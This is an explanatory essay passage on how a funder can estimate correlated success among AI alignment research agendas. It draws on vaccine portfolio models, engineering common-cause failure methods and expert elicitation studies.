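Economists added such numbers in 2020, when governments had to decide which COVID-19 vaccines to pay for before trials had finished. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) models a government that buys manufacturing capacity for several candidates at its own risk. Success meant producing an approved vaccine quickly and at large scale, so a candidate could fail in manufacturing as well as in clinical trials.

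In the model's appendix, Ahuja and colleagues tie the candidates together through four levels of possible problems. A candidate succeeds only if:

- no problem, such as an awkward property of the virus, prevents vaccines in general from working;
- no problem affects its platform, the broad technology that it uses, such as RNA;
- no problem affects its subcategory within that platform;
- no problem affects the candidate itself.

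The chance of success is the product of the four probabilities. In August 2020, the team set the overall level at 0.9 and every subcategory at 0.8. The platform level was 0.8 for established technologies such as inactivated viruses, 0.6 for RNA and 0.4 for DNA. RNA had never led to an approved human vaccine before the pandemic. The candidate's own probability rose from 0.14 before clinical trials to 0.5 in the last phase. The team based these figures on historical data and discussions with experts, and revised them as candidates moved through the trials.

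The formula derived above turns these probabilities into correlations. An RNA candidate in the last phase of trials has a 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.22 chance of success. For two such candidates, φ is 0.36 if they belong to the same subcategory of RNA vaccine and 0.23 if they belong to different ones. An RNA candidate and an inactivated-virus candidate at the same stage share only the overall level, so their φ is 0.04. The team never had to judge the correlations directly, because the correlations follow from probabilities that a vaccine expert can discuss one at a time.

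Even so, one pandemic could not show whether the figures were right. Several candidates succeeded, including RNA vaccines. Ahuja and colleagues had assumed fairly low individual chances and only a modest correlation. They wrote afterwards that the outcome might have been luck, or that they might have underestimated the chances or the correlation. Many successes at once would be unsurprising under any of these explanations.

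The same levels could organise a list of alignment agendas, with problems that affect the whole field, a family, one approach within the family, or a single project. But the vaccine model is a tree in which each candidate belongs to exactly one platform, and agendas do not always fit into a tree. In the running example, interpretability shares assumptions with both oversight and agent foundations, but those two share none with each other. A tree cannot represent this pattern, because grouping interpretability with each of the other two would also group those two together. A table that marks which agendas need which assumptions is more flexible. The vaccine team also had records of earlier vaccines to guide its estimates, and alignment has no comparable history.

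### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, because a second valve adds little protection if the same fault jams both. Govardhan Rao's thesis *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways to quantify such common-cause failures. An explicit method models each cause and its effects, as the four-assumption example does. An implicit method uses one parameter to cover the causes that nobody has modelled separately.

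The most widely used implicit parameter is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If two valves each have a 0.01 chance of failing when needed and β is 0.1, a common cause disables both with probability 0.001, while separate faults disable both with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. Common causes therefore account for more than 90% of the risk that both valves fail, even though they cause only 10% of each valve's failures.

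For identical components that rarely fail, β is almost equal to φ. This isn't true of alignment agendas, which are much more likely to fail than a valve is. Agendas with a 0.2 chance of success will often fail together by coincidence, so a funder can't use a typical β from engineering as a correlation.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of offshore oil and gas equipment, divides a common-cause failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the underlying reason a component fails, such as too much sand in a pipe. The coupling factor is what exposes several components to that cause, such as the use of two similar valves in the same stretch of pipe. The distinction applies well to alignment agendas. A model's concealment of its aims would be a root cause, and two agendas' shared reliance on what the model reveals under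 inspection would be a coupling factor. Researchers can remove that coupling factor by redesigning one of the agendas, even if they can do nothing about the concealment.

Engineers often estimate β with a scored checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) gives the scoring table for an early version by Humphreys, which covers eight categories. An assessor grades each category from A (worst) to E, adds up the points for the grades, and divides the total by 51,000 to get β. The result ranges from 0.001 for eight Es (51 points) to 0.3 for eight As (15,300 points). Each step from A toward E cuts a category's points to about a quarter.

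An annex to IEC 61508-6, part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional safety standard, presents a later checklist as a method for common-cause failures of hardware (IEC, 2010). The checklist has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, including physical separation, diversity of design, staff training and environmental testing, according to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024). That paper combines the standard's questions with others in a longer checklist, which covers whether the signal cables of the backup channels run separately everywhere and whether the designers of different channels worked without communicating.

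In the standard's method, each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. According to Hauge and colleagues, β is between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. They criticise the method as insensitive, because an engineer usually has to improve several answers before β changes. Govardhan Rao and colleagues add that the standard gives no basis for the points it assigns to each question, which makes it hard to add new questions.

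Field records suggest that the scale itself can be wrong. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and recommended β values of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. They concluded that earlier calculations may have overstated how reliable backup equipment is. Govardhan Rao argues the opposite, that the standard's estimates are often conservative and lead to unnecessary safety features. Her analysis of railway records also found that common-cause failures came mainly from operations, whereas the standard concentrates on design. A generic checklist can evidently err in either direction, depending on where people use it.

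Estimates of β can be uncertain even with good records. Hauge and colleagues counted 54 dangerous level-transmitter failures that automatic detection had missed, 13 of them in three common-cause events. Three ways of estimating β from these records gave 24%, 13% and 18%, partly because each gave a different weight to a single event that accounted for nine of the 13 failures.

A funder could write a similar checklist for pairs of agendas. It might ask whether both need access to a model's internal activity, whether both rely on the same human judges, and whether both have been tested only on the same few models. Such a checklist would prompt people to look for links that they might otherwise miss. The conversion from points to a correlation would have no failure records behind it, however, and the engineering experience shows how far such a conversion can be off even in a field that has them.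 (A rule that turns two agendas' answers into a covariance would be a simple kernel.)

### When the premises fail

The accuracy of the common-cause model depends on its list of assumptions and the two premises behind its formula. Each of the problems below can considerably change the correlations in the running example.

**Missing assumptions.** The example leaves out developers' unwillingness to pay for safety, the first failure mode on Dung and Mai's list. Suppose that all four agendas need developers to be willing, that the probability of this is 0.9, and that the chances in the table already implicitly account for it. Each agenda's chance of success stays the same, but every pair now shares one more assumption. The φ between oversight and control rises from 0.43 to 0.52, and the chance that at least one agenda succeeds falls from 0.53 to 0.50. Leaving out an assumption that only one agenda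 needs doesn't cause this kind of error, because the estimate of that agenda's chance can account for it. So a funder with time to look for more assumptions should look for those that several agendas might share.

Assumptions can depend on each other. For example, very rapid AI progress could undermine A2 by making models better at hiding their aims, and A4 by making models harder for people to judge. Suppose that gradual and sudden progress are equally likely, and that A2 and A4 each have a 0.92 chance of holding if progress is gradual and a 0.28 chance if it is sudden. Each still has an overall probability of 0.6, but the probability that both hold rises from 0.36 to 0.46. The φ between interpretability and control rises from 0.10 to 0.23, although the two agendas share no more assumptions than before. Oversight needs both A2 and A4, so its probability of success rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

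The remedy is to add the pace of progress to the model as a separate cause, much as the vaccine model places platforms above individual candidates. This works only for causes that someone has noticed. Werner and colleagues point out that in risk analysis there are sometimes too many underlying causes to model one by one, even though their combined effect is large. An overall parameter like β is then the practical choice, and a funder could use one alongside the listed assumptions.

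**Partial dependence.** In the model, an agenda always fails if one of its assumptions is unmet, but control might sometimes work even if people and weaker systems judge stronger ones badly. A noisy-OR model allows for this by giving each unmet assumption its own probability of making the agenda fail, independently of the others. A "leaky" version adds a background probability that the agenda fails for some reason outside the model.

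Let q be the probability that an assumption holds, and let w(X) be the probability that X fails because of it if it doesn't hold. In the joint probability, the assumption then contributes

q + (1 − q) × (1 − w(X)) × (1 − w(Y))

instead of just q. If w is 1 for both agendas, this is the original model. Suppose that an unmet A4 defeats control only half the time but still always defeats oversight. Control's chance of success rises from 0.38 to 0.51, and its φ with oversight falls from 0.43 to 0.29.

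Noisy-OR also reduces the number of judgements the expert has to make. Four yes-or-no assumptions can combine in 16 ways, and a full model of an agenda would need its chance of success in each. Noisy-OR needs only five numbers, one for each assumption and one for the background. For example, the expert would estimate how likely control is to fail if A4 does not hold but nothing else would cause it to fail.

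Werner and colleagues describe an experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel in which participants learned how three causes produced an invented effect, anti-gravity in an unknown type of rock, by setting the strength of each cause and watching what happened. Their answers were closest to the observed frequencies when they estimated leaky noisy-OR parameters, and furthest off when they estimated the conditional probabilities directly. This is encouraging, but the participants had watched the causes at work before they answered, which nobody can do with an alignment agenda.

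The background probability represents unlisted causes of failure that affect each agenda separately. It lowers each agenda's marginal probability of success but adds no correlation, so it does not solve the problem of missing assumptions. If an unlisted cause might affect several agendas at once, the model needs a shared term for it.

A common-cause model doesn't account for one agenda's results helping another. Hauge and colleagues exclude cascading failures, in which the breakdown of one component overloads the next, for a similar reason: the usual common-cause models can't represent them. Suppose that success in interpretability would raise oversight's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 when all of oversight's assumptions hold. The φ between the two agendas would then be 0.37 instead of 0.27. The funder has to model this help separately, as an arrow from the agenda that helps to the one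 it helps.

Some agendas need conditions that rule each other out, which can make their successes negatively correlated. The formula cannot represent this, because s is a probability and never exceeds 1. We can add a fifth agenda to the example, on safe designs for brain-like AI, and count it as successful only if the developers of the first advanced systems can use its results. If it can succeed only when A1 is false, and has a 0.5 chance of success in that case, its marginal probability of success is 0.1. It can then never succeed together with control, and their φ is −0.26. If it also had a 0.1 chance of producing usable results when A1 is true, φ would be −0.16.

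Incompatible methods can have a similar effect. Dung and Mai note that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering can all build on a model that already has most of its abilities, whereas debate and IDA assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. If success means that leading developers adopt a technique, then their choosing one way of training makes the techniques designed for the other less likely to succeed.

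To include such cases, the funder can go through every combination of true and false assumptions instead of using the formula. Four assumptions give 16 combinations. For each one, the funder multiplies its probability by the chance that both agendas would succeed in it, then adds the 16 products to get the joint probability of success. This also works when assumptions depend on each other, provided the 16 probabilities reflect that dependence.

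## Asking experts how strongly two agendas' fortunes are linked

A common-cause model includes only the links someone has listed. Alignment researchers may expect two agendas to succeed or fail together for other reasons, including some that are hard to state as yes-or-no assumptions. A funder can therefore also ask them about each pair directly and compare their answers with the model's estimates. Elicitation, a structured procedure for turning such beliefs into probabilities, can give quite different results depending on how the questions are worded.

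### Five ways to ask about one pair

The table shows five formats for asking experts about interpretability and oversight. The last column gives the answer in each format that would agree with the four-assumption model, in which interpretability had a 0.19 chance of success, oversight had 0.20, and φ was 0.27. All the agenda figures in this section are illustrative, like those in the model.

| Format | Sample question | Matching answer |
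|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Suppose you learn that interpretability has failed by its date. How likely is it that oversight succeeded? | 0.15 (or 0.42 if interpretability succeeded) |
| Joint probability | How likely is it that both succeed? | 0.08 |
| Direct correlation | On a scale from −1 to 1, what is the correlation between the two successes? | 0.27 |
| Verbal scale | Is the link between the two zero, low, medium, high or complete? | Between medium and high |
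| Concordance | Pick two laboratories at random. If the first is ahead in interpretability, how likely is it to be ahead in oversight too? | None |

The conditional question fits one-off events well, because it asks for an ordinary probability and needs no population of similar cases. Write P(B|A) for the probability that B succeeds given that A does. Then

covariance = p(A) × [P(B|A) − p(B)].

If experts are asked to suppose that A failed, the covariance is (1 − p(A)) × [p(B) − P(B|A failed)]. A consistent expert's answers give the same covariance whether they suppose success or failure, but errors matter much more when they suppose failure. If the expert says 0.10 instead of 0.15 for oversight's chance after interpretability fails, the implied φ rises from 0.27 to 0.52. A five-point error in the answer that supposes success would move φ by only 0.06. An expected failure should change an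 expert's estimate only slightly, so a small error in that change produces a large error in the correlation. For agendas that will probably fail, it is better to start by asking experts to suppose success.

The question should use the wording "suppose you learn that interpretability succeeded" rather than "suppose a grant makes interpretability succeed", because the second covers only how much interpretability's success would help the other agenda. Experts should also suppose they learn only whether interpretability succeeded, not why. Otherwise, an expert who pictures it failing for lack of funding will give a different answer from one who pictures models learning to hide their aims.

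Asking for the probability that both agendas succeed is even more sensitive to error, though it looks simpler, since a five-point error moves φ by 0.32. Werner and colleagues describe a study in which Abbas, Budescu and Gu elicited joint probabilities indirectly. They had graduate students choose between bets on people's heights and weights, and adjusted the bets until the students had no preference. A funder could do the same with hypothetical tickets that pay out if both agendas succeed.

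Werner and colleagues think that a related format deserves more use, in which experts estimate the chance that two quantities fall on the same side of their medians. For agendas, the equivalent is the chance that both succeed or both fail. But this works poorly when success is unlikely. Two independent agendas with a 0.05 chance of success each would have the same outcome about 90% of the time, which an expert could easily mistake for a strong link.

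Asking experts for the correlation φ directly requires only one number per pair of agendas, but the possible range of φ depends on each agenda's chance of success. In the running example, control has a 0.38 chance of success and agent foundations 0.05, so their φ must lie between −0.18 and 0.29. An expert who thinks the link is moderate could answer 0.5 without realizing that this is impossible, because the scale doesn't show these limits.

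Concordance doesn't suit agendas. It usually asks an expert to imagine drawing two people at random and estimate, for example, how likely the taller one is to also be the heavier one. Werner and colleagues point out that this requires a population to draw from, which agendas lack. The sample question in the table draws laboratories instead, but this measures whether laboratories that are good at one kind of research are also good at the other. That could be true even if the two agendas succeed or fail for unrelated reasons.

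### A verbal scale with numbers behind it

Many people would rather choose a word than a number. Engineers who estimate how often operators make mistakes have used such a scale since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst chooses one of five labels for the dependence between two errors, and each label has a value of K in the formula

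P(B|A) = (1 + K × P(B)) ÷ (K + 1).

If K is zero, A's occurrence makes B certain. As K grows, P(B|A) falls towards P(B), which is independence. When A and B have the same probability p, the labels translate directly into correlations. Subtracting p from both sides gives P(B|A) − p = (1 − p) ÷ (K + 1). Multiplying by p gives the covariance, and dividing that by p(1 − p) leaves

φ = 1 ÷ (K + 1).

| Label | K | φ | B's probability given A, if it was 0.3 | B's probability given A, if it was 0.001 |
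|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Low | 19 | 0.05 | 0.335 | 0.05 |
| Zero | ∞ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.001 |

The last column shows why the labels make sense for operators. If an error normally happens once in a thousand attempts, even "low" dependence makes it about fifty times as likely. But for an agenda with a 0.3 chance of success, "low" adds less than four percentage points. The scale also has nothing between 0.14 and 0.5, which is where two of the three highest correlations in the running example fall. An alignment researcher who says "medium" probably means something stronger than 0.14.

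Another difficulty is that the result depends on which agenda is A when the two marginals are unequal. Suppose an expert calls the link between interpretability and control "high". If interpretability is A, control has a 0.69 chance of succeeding given that interpretability succeeds, and φ is 0.31. If control is A, the formula gives interpretability a 0.60 chance of succeeding given that control succeeds. Both would then succeed with probability 0.23, which is impossible because it exceeds interpretability's overall chance of success. The less likely agenda should therefore always be A. The formula then never gives an impossible answer, and each label stands for a fixed share of the largest φ that the two marginals allow, with "high" meaning half and "medium" a seventh.

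Psychologists have tested a different verbal scale, with seven points from "very strong negative relationship" to "very strong positive relationship". It converts a score S into a correlation of (S − 4) ÷ 3, so the first step above "no relationship" already means a correlation of 0.33. The same word can evidently stand for very different correlations. A funder who uses a verbal scale should print the probabilities next to the words for each pair, so that the expert can object to them.

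### What happened when people tried the formats

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments comparing the accuracy of six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking directly for the correlation was the most accurate. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some basic statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, two stocks, or a stock and a market index. The researchers could compare each judgement with real data.

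Conditional probability ranked fourth for accuracy and was among the worst methods for coherence, meaning the answers often could not all be true together. Joint probability was the least accurate, and it frequently implied correlations outside the possible range. The students also found these two formats the hardest. Concordance was reasonably accurate, and the seven-point verbal scale did well on both accuracy and coherence.

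A second experiment came out of work on the reliability of British defence equipment. Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, identify four ways to obtain a covariance between two quantities X and Y:

- "Direct calculation" asks how far the expert's estimate of Y would move if the estimate of X rose by a given amount. Dividing the first change by the second and multiplying by X's variance gives the covariance.
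- "Direct elicitation of correlation" asks for the correlation.
- "Adjusted expectation" gives the expert the true value of one quantity and asks for a new estimate of the other.
- "Adjusted uncertainty" also supplies the true value, but asks how much less uncertain the expert now is about the other quantity.

The participants knew basic statistics and judged pairs such as male and female life expectancy in the same country. Werner and colleagues' review reports that direct calculation was the most accurate method, direct correlation and adjusted expectation performed about equally, and adjusted uncertainty did worst. Many of the adjusted uncertainty answers implied no correlation or a negative one, although every pair was positively correlated in the data. Elsewhere, the review cites the same experiment as evidence that asking for a correlation is more accurate than the alternatives. Because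 the two accounts conflict, the experiment is weak support for direct correlation.

Direct calculation has a simple counterpart for yes/no events. The expert gives B's chance of success twice, once supposing that A succeeded and once supposing that it failed, and

covariance = [P(B|A) − P(B|A failed)] × p(A) × (1 − p(A)).

The two answers also imply an overall chance for B, which the funder can compare with the one the expert gave earlier.

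Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014) tested a harder task in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*. Their 14 participants, nine graduate students and five researchers, judged how sulphur dioxide from groups of power stations related to fine particles in the air in Alabama. They received two large sets of simulated data a week before a half-day workshop. One set came from a model fitted to real measurements. For the other, the researchers had changed the strength of the correlations and made one of them negative.

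The study compared two question formats. In the conditional format, participants said in how many cases particle levels would be above their median when emissions from one or more groups of stations were above their own median. In the correlation format, they gave one correlation directly, then said how large each further correlation was relative to the first. Seven participants used the conditional format on the realistic data and the correlation format on the altered data, and the other seven did the reverse.

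| Data | Average error, conditional format | Average error, correlation format |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Altered | 0.49 | 0.46 |

These errors are large for numbers that must lie between −1 and 1. Participants gave clearly better estimates with the correlation format on the realistic data, but different people used each format on the same data, so some of the difference may be due to the people. When the researchers compared each participant's whole set of correlations with the true set, the format made no significant difference.

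The correlation format lost almost all of its advantage once the links stopped making physical sense. Perhaps the participants had relied more on what they knew about air pollution than on the data they were given. Alignment researchers would also have to rely on their understanding of how agendas work, and they have no data to correct it.

Skill at judging single quantities didn't carry over to judging how they were correlated. The participant with by far the best statistical accuracy on the single quantities gave some of the worst correlation estimates, and the participant with the best correlation estimates scored very poorly on the single quantities. So a good record of forecasting individual results isn't enough to show that someone can judge how two agendas are linked.

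### Why researchers disagree about asking directly

Other researchers consider it unreliable to ask experts for a correlation directly. Werner and colleagues cite three publications that take this view, one of which found that even trained statisticians had difficulty judging correlations from scatterplots. Another experiment found that people looking at a scatterplot judge how far it is from a perfect correlation rather than how strong the link is.

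Werner and colleagues attribute the good results from asking for correlations directly mainly to participants who knew enough statistics. They also note that most of the experiments used simple pairs such as height and weight, and they treat the apparent advantage of statistical formats as only tentative. In published case studies, analysts still tend to prefer conditional probabilities, often because their models require them as inputs.

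All of these experiments used quantities with known answers so that the estimates could be scored. Most people can estimate the correlation between height and weight from the thousands of people they have seen, but nobody has comparable experience with pairs of alignment agendas. The accuracy rankings partly measure how well each format helps people draw on what they remember, so they may not hold for agendas. The findings about coherence and difficulty are more likely to carry over, because people have to handle conditional and joint probabilities in much the same way whatever the subject.

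An expert may also understand how progress on two agendas is linked and still give the wrong φ for their successes. The experiments mostly concerned quantities that vary by degree, and experts learn what a correlation of 0.5 looks like from such quantities, whereas φ here describes two outcomes that are each either success or failure. Suppose progress on each agenda follows a normal distribution, the correlation between them is 0.5, and an agenda succeeds if its progress passes a threshold. The φ between the two successes is then 0.33 if each agenda has a 0.5 chance of success, and only 0.20 if each has a 0.05 chance, so an answer of 0.5 would be too high in both cases.

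For pairs of agendas, conditional probabilities therefore seem the better main format, even though they worked poorly with the MBA students. Some of their problems are avoidable. Moskowitz and Sarin, whom Werner and colleagues cite, also saw incoherent answers to conditional questions, but found large improvements when they gave experts a table of joint probabilities to work with, which has only four cells for two yes/no events. No experiment described here tested conditional questions with such a table on one-off research outcomes.

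### Common errors and how to reduce them

Illusory correlation is the tendency to see a link that isn't there, often because examples of it come to mind easily. Interpretability and oversight appear together in many safety plans, so researchers often think about them together. That could make their fortunes seem linked even to someone who can't name a condition that both depend on.

People also confuse P(A|B) with P(B|A). In the running example, control has a 0.80 chance of succeeding if oversight does, but oversight has only a 0.42 chance if control succeeds, because control is more likely to succeed overall. An expert who gives 0.42 when asked for control's chance given oversight's success lowers φ from 0.43 to 0.04. The opposite mistake, giving 0.80 for oversight's chance given control's success, would be noticeable because it implies that both agendas succeed more often than oversight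 does, which is impossible.

A third error is that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them does. If an expert puts the chance that interpretability and control both succeed at 0.15 instead of 0.09, the implied φ rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Asking for the chance that at least one succeeds doesn't help, because an answer that is too low also implies too much overlap. Both mistakes make the agendas look more correlated than the expert believes.

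Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, describe reducing such biases as a main objective of formal elicitation. Training is one way to reduce them. In Clemen and colleagues' work, training and feedback improved later answers in the statistical formats. Since experts cannot practise on finished alignment agendas, they could practise on other yes/no pairs with known results, such as whether two vaccine candidates for the same disease won approval.

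Experts should also give reasons before numbers. *Structured Expert Judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling of uncertainty* (Werner, 2018) develops a method in which experts set out and share what they know about a relationship before they quantify it. For two agendas, they could write down what would make both fail and what would let one succeed without the other. They need both lists because listing only common dangers is likely to make the link seem stronger. An expert who can't name anything that would make both agendas fail may notice that they had only an intuition that the two were linked.

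Asking an expert for both P(B|A) and P(A|B) catches many reversed answers. P(A|B) should equal P(B|A) × p(A) ÷ p(B), and a large gap means that at least one of the answers should be rechecked. Rephrasing the question as a frequency may also help, since research on single quantities has found that people judge frequencies more easily and accurately than probabilities. For example, a funder can ask about a hundred equally likely futures.

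### Twenty-two glaciologists and three ice sheets

In 2018, twenty-two glaciologists took part in a full-scale elicitation of this kind, estimating how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. The two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain, each lasted two days and used identical questions. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes the elicitation and refines the analysis.

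The experts estimated how much snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and discharge of ice into the sea would each contribute to sea level. They gave low, middle and high estimates for the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets, under two warming scenarios and at four dates. They also answered 16 test questions with known answers, which the analysts used to weight the experts.

The nine combinations of process and ice sheet form 36 pairs, which was too many, so the experts judged only 12. Nine of these were the three pairs of processes within each ice sheet. The other three linked discharge between ice sheets, and the experts judged them only for the year 2100 in the high-warming scenario. The group chose discharge because it considered it the most critical process for sea level. A funder with twenty agendas and 190 pairs would have to make a similar selection, and could start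 with the agendas that receive the most money. The pairs left out can still have a nonzero correlation, because Kurowicka and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a type of model in which two quantities with no direct link can be correlated through others.

For each chosen pair, the analysts wanted two conditional probabilities. The first, which they call central dependence, was the chance that one process would exceed its median if the other exceeded its own. The second used the 95th percentile instead of the median, to capture tail dependence, the tendency of extreme values to occur together. For example, if ice discharge from Greenland exceeded the experts' 95th percentile, they needed the chance that run-off would also exceed its 95th percentile. If the two processes were independent, that chance would be 5%.

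The second question was necessary because two quantities can be weakly linked overall but strongly linked at the extremes. The usual Gaussian model can't represent this, because its link always fades away in the far tails, however strong it is in the middle. According to Kurowicka and colleagues, this was the first time that analysts had elicited tail dependence and carried it through an uncertainty analysis. Including both kinds of positive dependence raised the estimated probability of very large rises in sea level. The original study gave at least a 5% chance of a rise of more than two metres by 2100. Two metres is more than twice the upper figure in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2013 assessment.

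If an agenda has a 0.05 chance of success, as agent foundations does in the running example, its success is like a quantity exceeding its 95th percentile. The question to experts has to be about that success itself, because a general sense that progress in agent foundations goes along with progress elsewhere is a poor guide to what its outright success would mean for the other agendas. Agent foundations might succeed because AI progress had been much slower than expected, for example, which would help any other agenda that needs time.

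### Correlations for vaccines and antibiotics

The glaciologists judged physical processes. *Accelerating vaccine innovation for emerging infectious diseases via parallel discovery* (Barberio, Becraft and colleagues, 2022) simulates a fund of 120 mRNA vaccine candidates for 11 emerging diseases to test whether private investors could profit from it. This example is closer to a research portfolio. The researchers needed correlations between clinical trial outcomes and obtained them without asking anyone to judge a pair.

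With advice from specialists in mRNA technology, they built a measure of the biological distance between two pathogens. It averages four comparisons: their place in the biological classification, qualitative features such as how they spread, quantitative features such as genome size, and the difference between their protein sequences. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the team set the correlation to 1 minus the distance. The highest correlation between two different pathogens was 0.64. The measure doesn't cover two vaccines for the same pathogen, so the team assumed a correlation of 0.8 for those.

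Applying the same rule to every pair makes the estimates consistent, but nobody checked whether a biological similarity of 0.64 means a correlation of 0.64 between trial results. The team also assumed that vaccines for "disease X", an unknown future pathogen, were independent of all the others because its biology is unknown. That doesn't follow, because all 120 candidates use mRNA technology, and a general problem with it could make the disease X vaccines fail along with the rest. Asking a specialist "Suppose you learn that most of the other candidates failed; how likely is the disease X vaccine to work?" might have revealed this possible link.

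In one project in Werner's thesis, experts judged how future rates of antibiotic resistance depend on each other, for example the resistance of *E. coli* to two classes of antibiotic in Britain. Like the glaciologists, they gave conditional probabilities that the rates would exceed set levels. The project aimed to inform decisions about research and development of new antibiotics, where it matters whether several existing drugs are likely to fail at the same time.

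### A question sheet for the six pairs

The sheet below combines these formats for the four families of agendas. Each expert first reads the written definitions of success, including which shared risks, such as the early arrival of advanced AI, they should leave out. The expert then gives a probability of success for each family and answers the following questions for each pair, with the less likely agenda as A:

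1. What would make both A and B fail? What would let one succeed while the other failed? Would results from either help the other?
2. Suppose you learn that A has succeeded, and nothing else. Out of a hundred such cases, in how many does B succeed?
3. Suppose instead you learn that A has failed, and nothing else. Out of a hundred such cases, in how many does B succeed?
4. Now suppose you learn only that B has succeeded. Out of a hundred such cases, in how many does A succeed?

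Each expert gives 22 numbers, four for the families and three for each pair. The funder then turns each expert's answers into a table of a hundred outcomes and shows it to that expert.

Suppose an expert gives interpretability and oversight a 0.20 chance each, and says that oversight would succeed in 40 cases out of a hundred if interpretability succeeded and in 20 if it failed. Interpretability succeeds in 20 of the hundred outcomes, and oversight in 8 of those. It also succeeds in 16 of the other 80, which makes 24 successes when the expert had said 20. If the expert lowers the answer after failure from 20 to 15, φ is 0.25. If they instead raise oversight's overall chance to 0.24, φ is 0.19. If they decide that interpretability's success would not help after all and lower the 40 to 20, φ is zero. All three corrections are arithmetically sound, so the expert has to choose between them. (Answers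 that are consistent for each pair can still be impossible in combination across all six.)

The table below lists the six pairs in the order in which the sheet presents them, with the answers that the common-cause model implies.

| A (less likely) | B | B succeeds if A did | B succeeds if A failed | A succeeds if B did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Oversight | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Interpretability | Control | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
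| Oversight | Control | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Agent foundations | Interpretability | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Agent foundations | Oversight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Agent foundations | Control | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Experts should give their own figures before seeing these, which could bias their answers towards the model's. Any differences are then worth discussing. Suppose an expert says that oversight would have a 0.35 chance of success if agent foundations succeeded, and the model has 0.20. The expert's written reasons may include an assumption that the model lacks, or a way in which theoretical results would help build oversight methods. If the expert gives no reason, the funder can ask the question again the other way round before changing the model.

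## Combining the answers of experts who disagree

Once several experts have filled in the question sheet, the funder needs to combine their probabilities into a single distribution, which is called pooling. The simplest method is to average them, but the average can contain correlations that none of the experts believes in.

### Where a pooled correlation comes from

If the funder averages the experts' joint distributions with equal weights, then for any two agendas A and B

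pooled covariance = average of the experts' covariances + covariance of p(A) and p(B) across experts.

The last term is the covariance of p(A) and p(B) across the experts, which is the average of p(A) × p(B) minus the average p(A) times the average p(B). It is positive if experts who are hopeful about A also tend to be hopeful about B. The formula follows from the definition of covariance. Each expert's joint probability is their own covariance plus the product of their marginals. Averaging these joint probabilities and subtracting the product of the pooled marginals leaves the average of the experts' own covariances plus the covariance across experts.

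Suppose half the panel gives every agenda a 0.5 chance of success, the other half gives every agenda 0.1, and everyone thinks the agendas are independent. The optimists' joint probability for any pair is 0.25 and the pessimists' is 0.01, so the pooled joint probability is their average, 0.13. The pooled marginals are 0.3, so the covariance is 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04 and φ is 0.04 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.19. Each expert's own covariance is zero, so the pooled correlation comes entirely from their disagreement about the marginals.

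The pool gives the funder a 0.64 chance that at least one of four agendas succeeds. If the four agendas were independent and each had a 0.3 chance of success, that chance would be 0.76.

If A succeeds, the pooled probability for B rises from 0.30 to 0.43, although no expert has changed their mind about B. The optimists gave A five times the probability of success that the pessimists did, so their share of the weight rises from a half to five sixths. In effect, the funder is assuming that the experts who were right about A will also be right about B, and whether that is reasonable depends on why the experts disagreed.

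### Alignment difficulty as a common factor

The experts may disagree about how hard alignment is. Most agendas have a good chance if it is easy, but few do if it is hard. In that case, a funder who doesn't know which half of the panel is right is uncertain about something that affects every agenda, so the correlation (φ = 0.19) is as real as one derived from a shared assumption.

Let e be the probability that alignment is easy, and let an agenda's gap be its chance of success if alignment is easy minus its chance if it is hard. If difficulty is the only link between A and B,

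covariance = e × (1 − e) × gap(A) × gap(B).

With e at 0.5 and both gaps at 0.4, this gives the 0.04 from the example. The gaps can differ. If agent foundations had a 0.06 chance of success in the easy case and 0.04 in the hard case, its φ with an agenda whose chances were 0.5 and 0.1 would be only 0.02. The gap could even be negative for an agenda for which a proof of impossibility counts as success.

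Researchers do disagree about difficulty in this general way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, whose list of problems Arb Research used, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Neither change of mind concerned a particular agenda. (Dalrymple's figure is also not an estimate of any agenda's success, since he may think the problem needs less solving.)

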